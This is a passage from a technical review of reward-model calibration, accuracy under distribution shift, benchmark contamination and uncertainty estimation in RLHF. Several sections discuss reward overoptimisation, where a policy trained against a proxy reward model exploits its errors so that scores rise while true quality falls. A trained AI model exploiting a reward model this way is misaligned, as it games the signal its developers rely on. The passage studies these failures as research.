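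The penalty involved only paraphrases, but it also reduced the accuracy lost to the other transformations. In chat, that loss fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. This suggests that many of the failures share a cause, dependence on exact wording. The second model was less accurate than the ordinary one on the original pairs in every category, perhaps because some of the ordinary model's success there also relied on wording. On safety, the second model was less accurate on the rewritten pairs too, so its smaller drop in accuracy was not an improvement and came only from starting lower.

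Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because Llama-3-70B rewrote both responses. That made their styles more similar and could have removed a difference in clarity that had made one of them better. The researchers checked only a few of the rewrites by hand.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applied the same benchmark to new reward models built on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It describes even minor transformations as causing large drops in accuracy.

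None of these tests measures calibration, although Wu and colleagues did examine the scores themselves and found that some transformations changed them drastically while leaving accuracy almost intact. If the two scores in a pair move by different amounts, calibration can change a lot before any ranking does, and an accuracy test would not detect it.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Benchmark results can rank reward models, but they can't show by themselves how much accuracy or calibration a model has lost to distribution shift. Most released reward models were trained on different data from one another, and a benchmark provides no in-distribution result for comparison. A model with 85% accuracy on a benchmark might have scored the same on its own validation set, or 10 points higher. The ranking also may not predict the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

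Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. Each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct, and the reward model has to score that one highest. They excluded the "ties" category, where several responses can be correct, and two models trained with quantile regression, because their scores do not have the right probabilistic meaning.

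Four scores become four probabilities through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, which is the correct behavior because Bradley-Terry training determines scores only up to an additive constant.

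The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw score by the sum of all four. In the example, this would give 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, which are not probabilities. Adding 5 to each score would change these to 32%, 27%, 23% and 18%. Elsewhere the paper notes that label-ranking models often output logarithms of the Plackett-Luce weights, so the omission may be only notational. If the researchers did use raw scores, their ECE would partly depend on an arbitrary constant added to the scores.

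They then pooled all four probabilities from every prompt and computed the ECE with ten equal bins. This ECE isn't on the same scale as one computed on preference pairs. Suppose a model always gives its favourite 97% and the other three 1% each, but its favourite is correct only 70% of the time. The gap for favourites is 27 points. The remaining responses are correct 10% of the time on average, a gap of 9 points, and they make up three quarters of the entries:

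ECE = 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135

The pooled ECE is half the model's 27-point overconfidence in the response it scores highest. With two responses instead of four, the same procedure would give the full 27 points. A model that assigned 25% to each of the four responses would have an ECE of zero.

Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, good calibration on pairs does not imply good calibration on the choice of the best response, or vice versa. They also found a related discrepancy in two small datasets, one of film ratings and one of German voters' rankings of political parties. Classifiers trained on pairs were well calibrated on pairs, but became poorly calibrated when the researchers combined their probabilities into a Plackett-Luce model.

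The ten best-calibrated reward models include Skywork models and models based on Llama. Calibration correlated most strongly with accuracy for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for focus, which tests whether a response stays on the question. It was weakest for mathematics and for precise instruction following, which tests whether a response meets exact constraints.

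The researchers suggest that responses can be more or less safe, or more or less on topic, so confidence can rise gradually with quality. In mathematics, a small mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Alternatively, the larger categories may contribute more entries to a pooled ECE, which alone would make their accuracy correlate more strongly with it.

Some correlation with accuracy is also expected, because ECE is calculated partly from accuracy. If two models both had 90% confidence in the responses they preferred, one with 80% accuracy would be overconfident by 10 points and one with 60% accuracy by 30. The more accurate model would have the lower ECE even though its confidence was no more responsive to difficulty. The correlation compares different models on one set of prompts, so it does not show that a single model's calibration worsens when its accuracy falls. In the Scale study, calibration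 and accuracy moved in opposite directions on the translated posts.

### An ordinal reward model on RewardBench

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports both accuracy and calibration. Its reward model takes a prompt and a response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. To calculate the probability that one response beats another, it adds up the probabilities of all the rating combinations in which the first response is rated higher. If response A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, while B is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5, A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

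One version of the model was trained only on preference pairs, and another was also trained on labels that rated each response as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). Both start from Qwen2.5-32B, which is also the baseline.

| Model | Accuracy in calibration test | ECE | Accuracy on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% | not reported |
| Trained on pairs | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
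| Trained on pairs and tiers | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The calibration test uses the tiers, and the accuracy reported with it appears to be the share of responses that the model assigns to the correct tier. Of the two trained models, the one trained with tier labels scores 10 points higher on this measure but 2 points lower on ordinary preference pairs. The model with the low ECE is therefore slightly worse at comparing responses, which is the task RLHF needs a reward model for.

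For general training data, GPT-4o scored each response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers converted the average into a tier. They checked solutions to mathematics and coding problems against known answers and moved the wrong ones to the bad tier. GPT-4o and people also verified the tiers in the test. A model can therefore lower its ECE by learning how GPT-4o separates normal responses from good ones. This may not make its confidence more reliable under other judges. Training on pairs alone, without tier labels, already accounts for 16 of the 21.5 points by which ECE fell.

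The model's probabilities for pairs would allow a direct test against preference labels, in the same way as for a Bradley-Terry model.

### When benchmark data overlap with training data

Benchmark results can look too good because of contamination, which means that the test pairs, or close copies of them, were in the training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats contamination as a known problem with RewardBench and therefore also reports an average over only PPE-Preference, PPE-Correctness and RMB.

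| Model | RewardBench | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Some of the other tests require picking the best of five or even 32 responses, which is harder than choosing between two, so the drop in scores from one column to the next doesn't measure contamination. The change in ranking is more informative. The Skywork model is 7 points ahead of GPT-4o on RewardBench and 8 points behind it on the other benchmarks. On PPE-Preference, which also uses pairs, it is 10.5 points behind.

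Either contamination or training data that resemble RewardBench in style would produce this pattern. For example, a reward model might have learned from other mathematics datasets to prefer boxed answers, without seeing any RewardBench pairs. In both cases, the benchmark is closer to the training data than one would expect of a separate test.

Overlap between training data and a benchmark can distort measured calibration as well as measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of new pairs with 90% confidence, so its ECE is 10 points. If it has memorised a fifth of the benchmark and is right on 99% of those pairs with 99% confidence, its measured accuracy rises to 83.8% and its ECE falls to 8 points. A developer who used that ECE to choose a correction would leave the model overconfident on new pairs.

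## What happens as the policy trains against the reward model

In RLHF, the reward model's scores help determine which responses it judges next, whereas a benchmark contains the same pairs for every reward model. A new dataset may contain few responses that the reward model misjudges, but training against the model increases the share it overrates and reduces the share it underrates, so errors that cancelled out at the start no longer do. Most evidence on this process concerns the true quality of the policy's responses or the reward model's accuracy, but Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) also measured calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

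### How selection turns unbiased errors into a bias

Best-of-N sampling shows the effect without any training. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The errors then average zero over all responses, and the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

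If a developer draws 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response has an average score of 3.31 but an average true quality of only 1.66. The other half of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed quality and error, which for averages of zero is

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

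True quality still rises with N here, but more slowly than the score. Quality would fall only with a different kind of error. The last column of the table also assumes that one response in 1,000 is faulty, with a true quality of −3 and a score of 10.

| N | Score of the kept response | Its true quality | Its true quality with rare faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
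| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The faulty responses lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points. But whenever a draw includes any of them, one gets the highest score. This happens in 6% of draws of 64 responses and 63% of draws of 1,000.

Selection lowers the reward model's accuracy even when no responses are faulty. If the reward model picks the highest-scoring response from each of two separate samples of 64, it ranks those two responses correctly only about 63% of the time. This is because their scores are closer together than those of random responses, while a given score predicts true quality no better than before.

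A reward model can stay calibrated even as selecting the highest-scoring responses lowers its accuracy. If its errors are independent and its confidence matched its accuracy at every score margin before selection, the two still match afterwards, because selection used only the scores. The margins between the selected responses are smaller, so confidence falls along with accuracy. High-scoring faulty responses break this match because the reward model is then most confident when it is wrong.

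The bias in the kept response's score also disappears if the reward model shrinks its scores correctly. Halving every score in the example would give the winner of 64 a score of 1.66, equal to its average true quality. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a general version of this fact in a proof, where each score equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy that chooses responses using only those comparisons then earns, on average, exactly the reward that the scores predict. But computing such scores requires the correct distribution of true rewards, and ordinary reward model training does not guarantee that a network's scores equal these expected rewards.

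### The experiments with a gold reward model

Overoptimisation is training, or selection, that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it precisely would have taken a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, as Ackermann and colleagues later did. This gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

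The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy, and the initial policy scores zero. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone. It is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 when N is 64. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

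The two formulas imply different rates of decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

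The researchers think the constant a partly reflects independent errors like those in the example above. They expect b to mostly reflect distribution shift. For example, a proxy may have learned to favour length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which the researchers interpret as a gradual gain in robustness. The curves alone don't prove this account, because they show how far quality fell but not how often the proxy misranked the later responses.

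With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Above that, more data led to higher gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score reachable at a given divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

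The gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues list such correlation as a reason their results might not carry over to human labels. Their design also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what those people actually want.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Quality also rises and then falls without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A length penalty changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation,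 and may have made it worse. Length is therefore unlikely to be the only feature involved.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in a full RLHF pipeline, overall performance rose and then declined, while the diversity of the policy's responses fell throughout training. When a policy concentrates on fewer kinds of response, the reward model will repeat any error it makes on them.

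The finding about KL penalties looks less general. When Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the penalty's reference policy to the latest policy, one of two models improved considerably, even though its reward model stayed the same.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. For a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and M comparisons, they prove

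gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum reproduces the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in optimisation. The second term is a ceiling set by the data, and once K exceeds it, further divergence cannot raise the guaranteed limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). The bound explains why gains level off, but it does not explain why they reverse.

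In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy. As the amount of training data, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M), which increases by only 40% when the data grows 500-fold.

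For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better when the labels had no noise. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The benefit of larger datasets may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next tests.

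### Accuracy on successive policies

Curves of gold scores measure the policy's performance, not the reward model's accuracy. To find out whether that accuracy falls as the policy trains, researchers need new labels for each new policy's responses.

While Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, its annotators compared responses in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2*, reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the reward model is not trained on responses from the latest chat version, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. This is useful testimony from a large project, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the claim, so it does not establish how fast accuracy falls.

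Such figures would also need careful interpretation, because a policy's responses may become more alike in quality as it improves, making the pairs harder for any judge to rank. Meta's annotators recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the reward model's accuracy varied widely with that rating.

| How much better | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
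|---|---|---|
| Significantly | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Moderately | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Suppose half of an early policy's pairs are in the top row and half are in the bottom row. The helpfulness model's accuracy is then 67.7%. If only a fifth of a later policy's pairs are in the top row, accuracy drops to 59.9%, even though the model is as accurate as before within each row. To measure the effect of distribution shift, researchers would have to compare accuracy within each row, or compare the old reward model with one trained on the new responses.

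Meta also looked for overoptimisation by scoring its policies with a second reward model, trained on varied public datasets. The two reward models' judgements did not diverge, which the company tentatively credits to its regular updates. However, Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT was higher when Meta's own reward models judged the responses than when GPT-4 did. The reward models may have favoured the policy trained on their scores, or GPT-4 may have favoured a model from its own developer.

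Experiments with artificial labels measure the change more directly, but their results differ. In the toy problem of Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly. In their later work with a strong gradient penalty, the reward model's loss fell, an improvement. Whether the reward model gets better or worse therefore depends partly on how the policy trains.

### When the size of the scores matters

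With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy weights each response by e^(score/β), so a larger β cancels out uniform overconfidence. Developers usually tune β by trial anyway, so this kind of miscalibration adds little work.

No single value of β can correct overconfidence that varies between inputs. Suppose a reward model gives pairs from two kinds of prompt a margin of 2, and so a confidence of 88%, but ranks 73% of the pairs correctly on familiar prompts and 56% on unfamiliar ones. If the reference policy writes each response in a pair half the time and β is 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one 88% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Raising β to 2 lowers this to 73%, which matches the reward model's accuracy on familiar prompts but is still far too high for unfamiliar ones. Raising β to 8 lowers it to 56%, which suits the unfamiliar prompts but discards most of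 what the reward model has learned about familiar ones. At any β, the policy moves equally far from the reference policy on both kinds of prompt, but it gains very little true quality on the unfamiliar ones.

Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, uses only the ranking. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the probability that it keeps a particular response as

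Fᴺ − Gᴺ

where F is the probability that a random response scores no higher than this one, G is the probability that it scores strictly lower, and no two responses tie. If a policy writes ten responses equally often and N is 4, the top response wins with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, whatever the scores are. They derive the formula for selection by the true reward, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model's ranking.

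Best-of-N is still vulnerable if the reward model is less reliable on some responses to a prompt than on others. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, suppose 32 of the 64 responses are of an unfamiliar kind, with errors twice as large. Their scores are more spread out, so one of them gets the highest score about nine times in ten, and the kept response has an average true quality of about 1.0. The formula from Gao and colleagues would divide the familiar responses' scores by 2 and the unfamiliar ones' by 5. Because the divisors differ, the correction changes the ranking, and selecting from the same 64 responses by corrected score raises the average true quality to about 1.5.

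Reinforcement learning methods differ in how much the size of the reward model's scores affects the policy's updates. Meta shifted and rescaled its reward model's scores to a standard spread before subtracting the KL penalty, partly to keep the two in balance. This removes an error in overall scale but preserves differences between prompts. The usual form of GRPO instead divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. A prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores then produces updates about as large as one whose responses have very different scores, so small margins no longer convey uncertainty to the policy, even when the reward model is well calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out this division to keep that information.

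### Calibration on the policy's own samples

Agnihotri and Kapoor say nobody had measured the calibration of rewards on a policy's samples as those samples change. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve mathematics problems. Each run had 100 training steps with 256 sampled solutions per step, for a total of 25,600 samples. They checked each sample against an answer key, which did not affect the reward.

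The reward came from a "decision model", a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an added layer that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question. The question was whether the solution's final answer was correct. The researchers averaged the probabilities over both orders of the two options, then corrected them with a two-parameter logistic curve. They fitted the curve to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and left it unchanged during training. For comparison, a "softmax judge" used the same underlying model, question and correction procedure, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

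All the measures in the table concern single solutions, not preference pairs.

| | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Both judges rated the solutions too low on average, but the decision model's average error was about half as large as the other judge's. Its error also stayed steady over the 100 steps, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the decision model.

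The result was worse on hard problems. In a separate run, the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. The ECE was 0.11, equal to the difference between these two numbers, so the model was overconfident across essentially its whole range of probabilities. It still separated correct from wrong solutions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

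Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the fixed correction, which they had fitted to a set of answers of mixed difficulty, 36% of them correct. This correction will tend to overestimate the chance that an answer is correct where only 17% are, and underestimate it where most are. That could explain the errors in both runs, since the policy solved more than 70% of MATH500, a standard set of test problems. If so, a reward model's calibration depends on how difficult the prompts are for the policy, and could change during training because the policy improves, even if no response looks unfamiliar.

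Outside mathematics, the same correction worked unevenly. Without new labels, the decision model's ECE was between 0.074 and 0.088 on general knowledge, instruction following and graduate-level science, but 0.142 on code. Before the correction, only 74% of the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct were correct. The softmax judge's correction made its calibration worse on all four subjects.

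The better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the decision model was 1.3 points more accurate on MATH500, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. One reason is that in 57% of the groups of eight solutions, all were correct or all were wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful information. The decision model was also better at ranking solutions, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

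This setup differs from RLHF because the judge predicts mathematical correctness, not which response people prefer. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model. Each reward had only one training run. The judge was about 15 times larger than the policy, which probably made it harder to exploit. On preference pairs from the public benchmark RM-Bench, an ordinary scalar reward model had a Brier score of 0.079 after correction, against 0.160 for the decision model. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with that scalar model, so its calibration during training could change quite differently.

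### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. *Llama 2* supports this practice, saying that a better reward model translates directly into a better policy if everything else is equal. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with similar loss on held-out pairs tend to reach similar gold scores at N = 1,000, whether that loss resulted from their size or the amount of data. But those held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, which is rarely true of a public benchmark.

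*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce better policies, and gives two reasons. First, benchmarks measure accuracy on other prompts and other models' responses, while RLHF uses the reward model only on the current policy's responses to RLHF's training prompts. Second, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate on those responses, the policy learns slowly when its likely responses all get nearly the same score, because the gradient then almost vanishes.

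They measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy writes to a prompt. For a given gain in reward, they prove that the required training time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often and a third, useless one almost never. One reward model scores them 0.99, 0.98 and −1, which ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.000025. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0. It wrongly places the useless response above the second one, so its accuracy is 67%, but its variance is 1. The lower bound on training time is about 34 times higher for the first model, even though it is more accurate. Rescaling the scores to a common range doesn't help, because the useless response's score already stretches the first model's range.

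The example also shows why the best reward model can depend on the policy. For a policy that often writes the useless response, the first model's scores would have high variance and provide a strong signal. Razin and colleagues prove that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a proxy with higher reward variance could train a policy better than the true reward.

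Their theory is about training speed, and learning quickly is no advantage if the policy learns the wrong behaviour. They acknowledge that lower accuracy makes overoptimisation more likely. Some of the proofs also assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response, which no language model has. Favouring fast training is also in some tension with calibration. A reward model that correctly reduces its margins on unfamiliar responses also reduces the reward variance there, so the policy learns more slowly from the scores that deserve less trust. A developer may want that, but it would count as a defect in a test of training speed.

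In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained policies with RLHF and checked how well each metric in their benchmark, PPE, correlated with the quality of the results. PPE has 16,038 human-labelled pairs with responses from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers and 32 responses each. The correlations are a better basis for choosing a metric than the assumption that accuracy is enough, but they may not hold for other policies and training methods.

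Comparing the two judges in the mathematics study provides a small test of the same question. On answers from PPE, the decision model's AUROC was 0.81 and the softmax judge's was 0.71, which would suggest a large difference in the policies they train. On the policies' own samples, the gap was only 0.013. This smaller gap was the better guide to the outcome in this case, because the trained policies were too close to tell apart. Part of the mismatch between the two gaps comes from the change of subject, since PPE covers five subjects and the training covered one.

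## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating uncertainty

If a reward model flagged inputs it couldn't score reliably, a developer could ignore the score, shrink it or ask a person for a label. Leike and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2018 as a stopgap. Researchers have since tried detectors, which measure how much an input differs from the training data, and methods that estimate how far a score might be from the true one. A detector could perfectly separate French inputs from English training data without showing which French response pairs the reward model misjudges, so how well it detects unfamiliar inputs is not evidence about the reward model's accuracy or calibration.

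### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues tested a detector on the same translated and randomly edited summaries that they used to measure accuracy and calibration. For a prompt x with responses A and B, its energy score is

S = −log(e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)))

A higher S is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give S = −2.31, while scores of 0 and −1 give S = −0.31, so the second pair counts as less familiar even though both margins are 1. The formula comes from work on classifiers, where the sum runs over the raw outputs for all classes. LeVine and colleagues chose it because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Many alternatives need access to the network's internal representations or its training data, which developers don't always release.

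They report two measures of detection, the AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair has a higher S than a randomly chosen ordinary pair, so guessing gives 50%. For the false-positive rate, researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary pairs as familiar, and the rate is the share of shifted pairs it also accepts. Some studies swap the two groups, but guessing gives 95% either way.

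| Post | Summaries | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Translated | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | English | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The paper's appendix probably misprints one of the false-positive rates behind this table. For translated posts, it lists 60.88% in French, 72.17% in German and 73.45% in Spanish, which average 68.8%, but the main results report 71.5%. A French rate of 68.88% would give both the average and the standard deviation in the main results.

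All these results are better than chance, but they are too weak for most practical uses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have translated summaries. At the threshold described above, the detector flags 29 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 ordinary pairs, so most of its warnings are false alarms.

Detection improved as LeVine and colleagues edited more of the words, and edited summaries were easier to detect than edited posts. The energy score was a better detector than the reward model's confidence. But it worked best on heavily garbled text, where this reward model was already well calibrated, and less well on translations and light edits to the summaries, where the model was most overconfident.

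### Familiarity and the level of the scores

The energy score S depends on the absolute level of the two rewards, so adding 5 to both lowers S by 5. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to both rewards for a prompt, so it doesn't train S to track familiarity. Classifiers have the same problem in theory, because their usual loss also ignores a constant added to every output. The detector's success on translations shows that the levels contain some information about familiarity in this reward model, but a second model trained on the same pairs could have quite different levels.

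S also depends on the quality of the responses, not only their familiarity. Two bad English summaries should both get low scores, which makes the pair look unfamiliar. The opposite error is more serious in RLHF, because training moves the policy towards responses with high scores. If the reward model overrates a strange response and gives it a 10, S falls to −10 or lower and the pair looks very familiar. LeVine and colleagues did not test the detector on responses from a policy trained against the reward model, the relevant test for RLHF.

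### From disagreement to score intervals

Uncertainty estimates attach a range to each score. The range should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, and not disagreement among labellers, which the predicted probability already represents. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for example, there is too little data to tell whether that probability should be 73% or 55%.

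One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several reward models, called members, that differ in their random starting weights or training data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a different random set of internal values each time. A Bayesian method with a Laplace approximation also uses one network. It fits a normal distribution around the best weights, making it wide in the directions where the training data barely constrain the weights, and calculates how much the score varies over that distribution.

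Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u for a response. *RewardUQ* turns them into the interval r ± β × u, where β scales the width. For an ensemble, r is the members' average score and u is the standard deviation of their scores. The following invented example uses five members and β = 2.

| Response | Members' scores | r | u | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.8, 1.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.57 to 1.83 |
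| B | 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.12 to 1.12 |

The average margin is 0.7, so the ensemble's estimate of the probability that a labeller prefers A is 67%. *RewardUQ* counts this judgement as unconfident because the intervals overlap. The largest margin within the intervals is 1.83 + 0.12 = 1.95 and the smallest is 0.57 − 1.12 = −0.55, so this probability could be anywhere from 37% to 88%.

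Intervals can overlap even when the members agree about the pair. If every member had instead scored B exactly 0.7 below A, the intervals would overlap about as much as before, although all five would agree on the ranking and the margin. Their scores would differ only by a constant that Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this free constant also makes the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores meaningless. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the minimum is always that member's score, and the other members have no effect. Their solution adds a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

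[r(x, A) + r(x, B)]²

This penalty pulls the average of the two scores in each training pair towards zero, which gives the ensemble members a common level. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that others often overlook.

The Bayesian head used in *RewardUQ* has a related problem. It calculates the score from z, the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and its uncertainty is

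u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the training pairs

z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights before seeing any data. The sum contains only differences, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about features that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt. Suppose λ is 1 and there are 100 training pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in one feature and have the same value in a second, shared feature. For a new pair with a value of 1 in the shared feature and values of 0.5 and −0.5 in the other, each score has an uncertainty of 1.00, but the margin has an uncertainty of only 0.10. Checking whether the scores' intervals overlap would therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty in this method's rankings.

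### How four methods compare

The researchers behind *RewardUQ*, at ETH Zurich, compared four methods. They trained each on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench.

| Method | Source of the variation in scores |
|---|---|
| MLP ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of small weight updates to one language model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random masks in a policy trained by DPO, with implicit rewards |
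| Bayesian linear head | a normal distribution over the weights of one final layer |

The language models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Skywork had built its models from Qwen3 and trained them on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require. They also repeated the training on two other preference datasets.

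To compare the methods, they calculated a ranking score that rewards correct judgements whose intervals do not overlap and penalises wrong ones. Let a be the accuracy, t the share of all pairs that a model judges correctly with separate intervals, and f the share it judges wrongly with separate intervals. Then

ranking score = t / [a + 0.2 × (1 − a)] − f / [(1 − a) + 0.2 × a]

A model with 80% accuracy, t = 40% and f = 4% scores 0.37. If f doubles to 8%, the score falls to 0.25, although accuracy is unchanged.

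The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP ensemble beat it when the training set was UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, because they depend entirely on the starting model's representations. The LoRA and dropout methods, which adapt the language model, did better than the frozen methods on the general-purpose models. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

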